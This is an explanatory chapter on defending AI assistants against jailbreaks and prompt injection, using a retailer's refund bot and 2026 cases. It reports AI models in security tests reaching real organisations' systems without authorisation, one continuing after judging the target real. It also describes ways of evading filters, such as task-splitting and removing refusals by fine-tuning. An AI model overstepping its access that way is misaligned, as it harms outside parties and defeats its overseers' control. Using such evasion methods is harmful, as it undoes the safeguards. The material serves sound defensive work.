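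The success criterion should describe the harm itself wherever possible. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automated attackers had learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times. The repetition made the model likely to echo the phrase but did not show any real weakness in the defence. They then checked all successful attacks by hand. A tester can grade a refund request by comparing it with the order record, which is easier than judging how harmful a paragraph is.

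The same report should include false refusals, because a system that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero. When Nasr and colleagues added the Protect AI filter to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed fell from 74% to 39%, and the search program still succeeded on 90% of its attacks. The genuine requests in the test should include some that resemble the forbidden ones. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its more than 1,000 expert-written attack prompts, on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, with a harmless counterpart and scores the two kinds separately. For the retailer, the harmless counterpart of a fraudulent email is an angry one from a customer who is owed a refund.

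## Limits on who can use the model, and how

In the sample test report for the retailer's assistant, the testers assumed an attacker who knew the system prompt but had no copy of the model, so their result doesn't apply to anyone who has a copy. *Access constraints* are limits on who may use a model, how often, and how much of its internals or output they see. They restrict attackers to the access the testers assumed.

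### What each level of access allows

Most people who use a language model see only its answers. Some services also return scores, such as the probability of each token. Others let customers fine-tune the model by uploading examples, which the provider uses to train a customised copy that it runs on its own machines. Someone who holds the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it anywhere and change it however they like.

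| Access | What the attacker gains | Claims that lapse | Claims that can still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Can try prompts and keep those that work | Failure rates measured on ordinary requests | Results of adaptive tests with the same access and budget |
| Scores as well | Can see that a change helped before any attempt succeeds | Results of tests in which attackers saw only answers | Certificates |
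| Fine-tuning | Can train the refusals away | Claims about how the original model behaves, including certificates | Claims about filters and limits that the provider runs around the model |
| Weights | Can remove the filters, retrain the model and attack it without limit | All claims about what the attacker's own copy will refuse | Certificates for the original service, and limits enforced in other systems |

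Showing users a filter's scores can help an attacker get past it. Suppose a filter gives an attacker's message a score of 0.95 and blocks anything that scores 0.50 or more. The attacker has 20 possible rewordings, which can be combined. Ten lower the score by 0.05 each and ten raise it by 0.05 each, but the attacker doesn't know which are which. Of the 1,048,576 combinations, the only one that gets through uses all ten helpful rewordings and none of the others. If the service shows scores, the attacker can test each rewording alone and work out the right combination after 21 queries. If it shows only "blocked" or "allowed", each rewording tested alone is still blocked, so the attacker can't tell which ones help, and guessing combinations would take about half a million tries on average.

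Real filters are less tidy than this, and attackers have better methods than guessing. Vassilev and colleagues report that a typical black-box attack on a classifier takes fewer than 1,000 queries, which suggests that coarser outputs slow attackers down but don't stop them.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Shah and colleagues needed only about 100 pairs of prompts to train strong refusals into several models, and removing refusals may not take many more. The provider can screen the uploaded examples, test the fine-tuned model, and still filter every request, but none of these checks apply to someone who holds the weights.

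Stealing the model doesn't invalidate a certificate for the original service. If that service runs erase-and-check and the filter catches a request, a thief who has studied the filter still can't get that request past it by adding tokens within the limit, because the proof doesn't depend on keeping the filter secret. But the thief has no reason to run the filter on their own copy.

### Open-weight models

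Developers of *open-weight* models publish the parameters for anyone to download, so they can't require a login, count attempts or withdraw the model later. Restrictions on a closed model achieve less when open models can already do what those restrictions are meant to prevent.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a small but direct comparison between Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, and other models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tried the same tasks on the other models, and Kimi K2.7, which is open-weight, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. For these flaws, then, restricting access to Fable 5 gave little protection against an attacker who could download Kimi. However, the comparison covers only what was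 in one report, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the report was no cause for alarm. It doesn't show that open models can match closed ones on harder attacks.

In Gray Swan's prompt-injection tracker, an open model from Nvidia did far worse than the closed Gemini 4 Argon. But these were the worst and best performers, so the gap doesn't show that openness causes the weakness. For jailbreaks, an open model's score at release matters less, because anyone can train away its refusals.

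### Counting attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Attempts | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63.2% |

If an attacker has a 1% chance of success per attempt, a limit of ten attempts a day keeps their chance of succeeding at least once to 9.6% on the first day. That chance passes 50% by the end of the first week, and with 100 accounts the attacker could make 1,000 attempts in a day. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on the checks that make accounts hard to get.

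Suppose the service verifies every customer's identity and closes an account after five blocked requests. An attacker then has a 4.9% chance of succeeding with each identity and would need about 20 identities on average. But the rule can't count blocked requests indefinitely, because harmless requests are sometimes blocked too. Cunningham and colleagues measured one refusal per 2,000 requests on real traffic. At that rate, a customer who sent 10,000 harmless requests could have about five blocked.

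The formula fails when attempts aren't independent. A 1% average might mean that one wording in 100 always works and the others never do. Sending the same wording 1,000 times would then still have only a 1% chance of success, while trying 100 different wordings might guarantee it. Later attempts are more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from earlier ones, and less likely if the defender updates the filters in the meantime.

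Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, describes a test of the model's filters in which an automated attacker may call the protected model up to 400 times per task. The attacker is told when a request is blocked, and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. Each call builds on what the attacker learned from earlier ones, so its overall chance of success can't be calculated as if the calls were independent, which would give a 98% chance of at least one success in 400 calls at a fixed 1% each. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust to this attacker as Fable 5.

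### Practising on another model

A rate limit restricts only the attempts made on the service itself. Attackers can practise on a similar model they run themselves, where the limit doesn't apply, and then send the service only the attacks that worked. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that input changes made to fool one network often fooled others that had been trained separately.

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts on a model at home and keeps five attacks that succeed. If each has a 30% chance of also working on the retailer's assistant, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 83%. The retailer sees only five messages, well within any reasonable limit on the number a user can send.

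Attackers can also build a practice model through *distillation*, training it on another model's answers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) lists distillation among the activities that Fable 5's filters are meant to detect. Rate limits help here too, because making a good copy usually requires many answers.

### Monitoring across conversations

A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over several. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of attacks. Their task was to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the filters blocked them when they stated their aim.

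In ten sessions, they instead split a task into pieces that looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a weaker model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's harmless-looking material. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components in fresh conversations, and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. If so, these sessions added little danger, but Anthropic's report doesn't include a test of weaker models working alone.

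A provider can look for such patterns only if it keeps records. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5, although it admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this causes real problems with customers. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users to cover more context, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Monitoring can connect pieces that one person requests across several conversations, and sometimes across several accounts, but not pieces that the person gets from another company's model.

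### Protecting the weights

All these controls depend on the weights staying with the provider. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model at the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Encryption protects a stored copy, but the provider has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so it also has to control which people and programs can access the machines running it.

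Another safeguard is to cap how fast the machines that hold the weights can send data to the outside world, so that the security team has longer to notice a theft. If the weights fill a terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second, but would need about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Text answers are small, so a cap need not interfere much with the service, though a busy service would need a higher one. Early detection matters because a provider can't recall a copied file the way it can close an account.

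### Tiered access in 2026

Skills that help a defender find a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave different groups of users different access to their models' cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, the company's programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the usual system-level filters on security work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity tasks such as developing exploits. Applicants go through identity verification and sign legal attestations. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also required a hardware security key for every individual account, which makes a stolen password less useful.

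OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's training made it refuse them. To remove the refusals, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. A thief would have to do similar retraining on Sol's weights, but not on GPT-5.6-Cyber's. Blue may help more with the routine defensive work it is meant for, which this test doesn't measure.

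When OpenAI announced Astra's release in September, it reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk than from other accounts. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because 8.5% of the test requests still got through, it makes sense to back up the model with filters and account monitoring.

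Anthropic released the same model weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has filters to detect dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. On most interfaces, a flagged cyber request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations, with some of the filters relaxed. At launch in September, it was available through Anthropic's verification programme for life sciences, and Anthropic planned to add the programme for cybersecurity.

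Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their filters, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known Firefox flaws, in a test without some of the browser's usual protections. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the filters triggered consistently in its capability tests.

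Customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Anthropic's Claude Security, which uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches for a person to review. The product is available to every enterprise customer. This restricts how people use the model more than who can use it, since they get its help with one task but can't give it arbitrary instructions.

Access tiers hinder defenders who are excluded or placed in a lower tier. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying a TechCrunch report from November 2026, cites security researchers who say that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. The limits also hold back attackers who want exploits that only the best closed models can write.

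### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, after more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. On 12 June, the company received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

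According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company later confirmed that the order followed the Amazon report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code". Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known flaws, and its 30 June account added the exploit demonstration. Press coverage, including Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, relied heavily on the company's posts, so the government's side is much less clear.

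Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. While the models were offline, it trained a new filter against the reported technique. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

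Unlike patching the filter, withdrawing access worked against every possible prompt, including any that nobody had found, and didn't require anyone to understand the jailbreak first. The government could also reverse it once the evidence was available. Withdrawal was possible only because Anthropic held the weights, and nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, which could do the same things.

The shutdown was also far broader than the order. A company that had already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving the Americans. The first customers to get a model back were organisations that the government had approved by name or type, even though their version had fewer safeguards. Identity checks thus affect both whom a provider lets in and how precisely it can cut people off.

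The new filter supports a much narrower claim. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases", and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 99% is a share of attempts or of target programs, so the figure doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by repeating the technique. The figure also covers only one technique, which the developers had trained the filter to stop, and a different technique could have a very different success rate.

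Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is better evidence than the 99% figure because outsiders did the testing, but it still covers only the attacks people tried. Anthropic considers full robustness to jailbreaks probably impossible. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, notes that the patch's new filter also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

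Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might help a government decide when a finding justifies a shutdown, but someone would still have to score the jailbreak quickly, with incomplete information.

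### Verified users and outside text

Verification establishes who somebody is, and perhaps what they have promised, but a verified user can still break the promise or lose control of the account. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and of harm by the model itself. The chance that at least one user misuses the model or has their account taken over grows with the number of users, and OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. As an illustration with invented figures, if 5,000 people had access and the chance of either happening was one in 10,000 per person per year, the chance of at least one case would be 39% a year. No realistic identity check brings the risk to zero, so monitoring and the threat of prosecution still matter after a user has been approved.

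A prompt injection gets around access limits more simply, because the attacker doesn't need an account. When a fraudster emails the retailer, the assistant reads the message through the retailer's own account, which is verified, paid for and within its rate limit. Even if the developer required a passport and a hardware key from every employee of the retailer, the email would be just as dangerous. The retailer could limit how many messages it accepts from one address, but an attacker can easily create more addresses, and one email may be enough. If the injection works, the payment service receives the refund request from an assistant that is authorised to send it.

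## Limits on what outputs can trigger

The payment service can check each request against the order record before transferring any money. It can't detect whether an email has fooled the assistant, because the requests look the same either way. The check is an *action constraint*, a limit on what a model's outputs can cause, enforced by software outside the model.

One reason to constrain a model's actions is that some input may always fool it. Adaptive attackers have already got past most of the trained defences against injection that researchers tested. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this problem may be permanent, because whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, and an attacker can always invent a context that makes a forbidden action look legitimate. Tighter rules will also block people with a genuine reason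 for the same action. For example, a fraudster and an honest customer could both write "Your colleague approved this refund by phone."

This argument doesn't prove that every future model will be vulnerable, but as long as nobody can rule out a successful attack, the retailer needs a limit on the loss that doesn't depend on how the model reads a message. The payment service provides such a limit by comparing two numbers. A second language model reviewing the first one's requests would not provide one, because an attacker may fool both.

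### Least privilege and the reference monitor

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the permissions that its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries needs to read the current customer's orders, but not to read anyone else's or change prices. Even an attacker who takes complete control of the model can't use permissions that it was never given.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it may take there. It advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for. For the retailer, this means tying each refund to the logged-in customer instead of giving the assistant general permission to issue refunds.

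A *reference monitor* is a checker through which every action must pass. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives three requirements for one, taken from a 1972 study of computer security. The monitor must be tamperproof, the system must invoke it for every action, and it must be small enough to verify completely. A line in the system prompt such as "Never refund more than 50 euros" meets none of these requirements. Later text may override the line, the model may overlook it in a long conversation, and nobody can verify how a large network will apply it to every message.

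### The refund cap

Suppose the retailer allows the assistant to refund only the logged-in customer's own order, up to 50 euros, once a day. The payment service handles each request as follows:

1. Take the customer's identity from the login session, ignoring any name or number the model supplies.
2. Look up the order, and reject the request if the order belongs to someone else.
3. Reject the request if it exceeds 50 euros or the customer has already had a refund that day.
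4. Record the refund and pay it to the card used for the order.

An email can no longer trigger a refund by itself, because it doesn't come with a login session. The assistant can only ask the sender to log in. If attackers take over 200 customer accounts, the most they can cost the retailer is

200 accounts × 1 refund × 50 euros = 10,000 euros a day

This limit holds even if the model does everything the attackers ask, and a more robust model can reduce the expected loss below it. Suppose each account sends 500 messages a day, and each message has the same independent chance of fooling the model.

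| Chance that one message succeeds | Accounts that get a refund, on average | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | €10,000 |
| 1% | 198.7 | €9,934 |
| 0.1% | 78.7 | €3,936 |
| 0.01% | 9.8 | €488 |

A model that resists 99% of messages barely reduces the loss, because the attackers can make so many attempts. Unlike the 10,000-euro limit, the lower rows also depend on a measured success rate, which a better attack could raise.

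The limit has assumptions of its own:

- Attackers control no more than 200 accounts, which depends on the login checks and account limits.
- The payment service gets the customer's identity from the session. If it accepted a customer number from the model, an attacker could claim refunds on anyone's orders. With 40,000 eligible customers, the possible loss would be 2 million euros a day.
- The service handles requests for the same account one at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass the daily check before the service records either refund.
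- The order records are correct, and attackers can't change them.
- The assistant has no other way to give away money or goods, such as issuing vouchers or sending replacements.

The rule is also badly written, because it lets a customer claim 50 euros on the same order every day. Someone who bought a lamp for 60 euros could collect 1,500 euros in 30 days, and the 200 accounts together could collect 300,000. The service should also reject any refund that takes the total for an order above its price. If each account has one 60-euro order, the attackers can then collect at most 12,000 euros, however long they continue. Somebody needs to check the rule as well as the code, because correct code will still enforce a bad rule.

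### Separating the plan from the data

The refund rule is short because the assistant has only one risky action. An assistant that plans varied tasks needs a more general method, such as CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). CaMeL fixes the plan before the assistant reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues did not attack defences of this kind.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides work between two models. Suppose a shop employee asks the assistant to answer today's emails about late parcels by giving each sender their delivery details.

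1. A *privileged* model reads the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a program that fetches the emails, finds the order number in each, looks up the delivery details and sends them to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Whenever the program needs information from an email, a *quarantined* model reads the email and returns a value such as the order number. This model has no tools.
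3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may see it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and blocks any call that it doesn't allow.

An emailed instruction to refund 500 euros has no effect here because the program has no refund step. Outside text may influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*.

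The sender might still quote another customer's order number and receive that customer's address. The program runs as planned, but with a value the attacker chose. The policy has to stop this attack, for example by allowing delivery details to go only to the customer who placed the order.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policy checks only the current call, its inputs and where those inputs came from. A limit of one payment a day also depends on earlier calls, so the payment service should still enforce it.

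### CaMeL on the AgentDojo tasks

Other researchers have since tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for tool-using assistants. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, compared CaMeL with no defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran AgentDojo's banking tasks with CaMeL's policy checks switched off and on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each system completed when not under attack, and how often attacks succeeded.

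| Tasks and model | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, policy checks off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

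(The banking counts include only runs that finished.)

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks even without policy checks. Garby and colleagues paired banking tasks with attacks and found that in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a step the task's plan would never contain. The policy checks blocked the remaining attacks but also made many legitimate tasks impossible. Both teams were promoting alternatives to CaMeL, and the banking results come from only 16 tasks, each run three times.

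A score of zero on these attacks is weak evidence by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their version of the test even without CaMeL, and they warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed. CaMeL's design gives a better reason for confidence, because the model writes its plan before reading an email, so the email can't influence the plan.

Planning in advance makes some work harder. The privileged model has to write code that handles each tool's output before it has seen any, so developers must document the format beforehand. On another set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. They had switched the policies off, so these figures don't include the effect of policy checks.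 *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than lightweight filters.

Some tasks require the assistant to take instructions from outside text. In one banking task, it must read a file and follow the instructions in it. In two runs with the policy checks off, the privileged model wrote a program that could turn any instruction in the file into a tool call, so whoever wrote the file controlled the assistant's actions.

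### How far the guarantee extends

Sources disagree about what has been proved about CaMeL. Shkolnikov lists its policy as proved for the agent's tool calls. Garby and colleagues say that it has no comparable soundness theorem, and that its developers call formal proof a "crucial direction". They also found cases where CaMeL's labels failed to follow a value through the program, which could let private information past a check. CaMeL's design is strong, but its guarantee does not yet extend to the running software.

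Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and verified its label tracking with a proof checker. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate with policy checks on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models.

The agent completed more tasks partly because its planner could make exceptions in advance, letting a particular piece of outside data control a sensitive action. Both successful attacks used such an exception. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the exception, the agent would have blocked the attack, but it also couldn't have paid a genuine bill.

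A guarantee for one agent may not hold when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built systems in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to specialised ones, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator sometimes included outside text in its instructions to another agent, and that agent treated the whole message as a trusted request. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent.

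All the remaining successful attacks came through these messages. The low success rate was measured on fixed attacks and might be much higher for an attacker who targeted this weakness. When the researchers changed the interpreter to send outside text separately from instructions, no attack succeeded.

### Simpler designs for narrow assistants

A shop assistant may not need to write programs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend restricting what an agent can do so that untrusted input it has read can't trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns, applied here to the retailer.

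| Pattern | How the assistant works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Get it to pick the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading any emails | Change the content of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only "complaint" or "not a complaint" | Get their own email misclassified |
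| Dual model | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined one reads the emails | Change the values taken from their email |
| Code then execute | The privileged model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values taken from their email |
| Context minimisation | The model turns a question into a database query, and the system deletes the question before the model writes the answer | Influence the query |

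An action selector would suit many of the retailer's customers, who mostly want a tracking link or a returns form. A fraudster who tricks the assistant into sending the wrong form gains nothing. However, the assistant can't deal with an unusual complaint and has to pass it to staff.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick check for any design. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

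- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised by a person or another reliable check. The retailer's assistant has all three, since it reads emails, looks up orders, and issues refunds. The retailer could accept messages only from trusted senders, remove access to customer records, or have the assistant draft refunds and replies for staff to approve. The payment service might count as a reliable check on refunds, but it doesn't check replies, which could reveal a customer's address.

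The rule is easy to apply but coarse, because it treats a one-euro voucher and a large bank transfer alike. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege, which would set different limits for the two.

### Proven actions, measured answers

An injection can affect a system's actions, its written answers, or both. Shkolnikov's design has a proven limit for actions and a measured defence for answers. Each input gets a trust level based on the channel it arrives through, and nothing in its text can raise that level. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages.

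When the system combines several inputs, the result takes the lowest of their trust levels. The monitor allows an action only if the inputs controlling it reach a set trust level. Shkolnikov checked these rules on 8,729 input configurations and found none in which a low-trust input authorised an action or changed the system's task. Because combining inputs can never raise the trust level, the result extends to any number of steps. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so it holds even if the supplier has tampered with the model.

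To answer, the model first rewrites each low-trust input as plain facts and removes any commands. It then writes the answer from these facts, each marked with its source. In tests on Gemma 4 26B, an open model, this raised the share of injected instructions that the system resisted from 27% to 94%, but lowered the share of ordinary tasks done well from 77% to 73%.

Against attackers who adapted to the defence, the system resisted in 87% of 30 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 95%. In one of the failures on the original test, the system wrote a haiku instead of a summary. No attack in either test authorised an action.

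The measured results come from small samples and a single model, and Shkolnikov tested his own system. The proof does not depend on sampling, but it assumes that the operator assigns every input to the right channel and that nobody has tampered with the monitor or the software that carries out actions. If the retailer's mail system sent customers' emails through the operator's channel, a fraudster's email could authorise a refund without violating any rule.

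### When people approve

Staff could review refunds above 50 euros, but people approve requests out of habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. If staff receive 60 requests a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, they will see a fraudulent one about every 17 days, after approving around 1,000 honest ones.

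If the assistant summarises each case for reviewers, a fraudster's email can shape the summary and mislead them too. The approval screen should instead take the amount, the order and the refund history directly from the shop's records. If software rejects every request that breaks a clear rule, reviewers also have fewer cases and more time for each.

Reviewers still make mistakes, as when a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. The retailer can estimate how often its staff approve fraudulent requests by occasionally adding fake ones and counting how many they approve.

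### Harm within the limits

The cap still permits refunds that the shop doesn't owe, so the shop in the example can still lose 10,000 euros a day even when every check works. A lower cap reduces this loss but sends more honest customers to staff. The shop has to choose a loss it can afford and watch for unusual patterns, such as 200 accounts all claiming exactly 50 euros.

Some outputs can cause harm without a tool, such as weapon-making instructions that a user gets from the chat window without involving the payment service. Meta says that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers or stop attackers from getting help from an agent. Developers still depend on training, filters and access constraints to address these threats and harmful answers on permitted subjects, such as the meal planner's toxic recipes.

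Software can restrict some features of the text. For example, it can remove links to outside websites from the assistant's replies, so that a fraudster can't use the shop's name to send customers to a fake login page. But no simple comparison can determine whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous.

### Testing the boundary

The people who set up a boundary may be wrong about whether it works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment.

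The earliest incidents happened in April 2026. Anthropic discovered them in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Six runs had reached the three organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of them when it published its account, and neither had noticed the activity before.

Anthropic had switched off its usual filters and monitoring for these tests to measure what the models could do, so isolating the test environment was especially important. The models' own judgement was not a dependable substitute for isolation. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but an older model continued after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

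Spot checks of the records would probably have missed the six affected runs, because a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machines could have revealed the open connection before any model used it. Anthropic says that checking all internet access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

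The retailer can test its payment service just as directly, by sending it requests without using the model.

| Test request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| 50 euros on the customer's own 60-euro order | Paid |
| 50.01 euros on the same order | Rejected |
| A negative amount, or an amount in another currency | Rejected |
| 50 euros on another customer's order | Rejected |
| A valid order, but no login session | Rejected |
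| Two valid requests at the same moment | One paid, one rejected |
| Another 50 euros on the same order the next day | Rejected, because the total would exceed the price |
| Valid refunds on two orders, at 23:59 and 00:01 | Depends on the definition of "a day" |

If "a day" means a calendar date, attackers with two suitable orders on each of the 200 accounts could take 20,000 euros within a few minutes around midnight. Requiring 24 hours between refunds would prevent this. The retailer should repeat the tests after every software change. It should also try to reach the bank, the voucher system and the warehouse from the assistant's machine, since any connection that bypasses the payment service also bypasses the cap.
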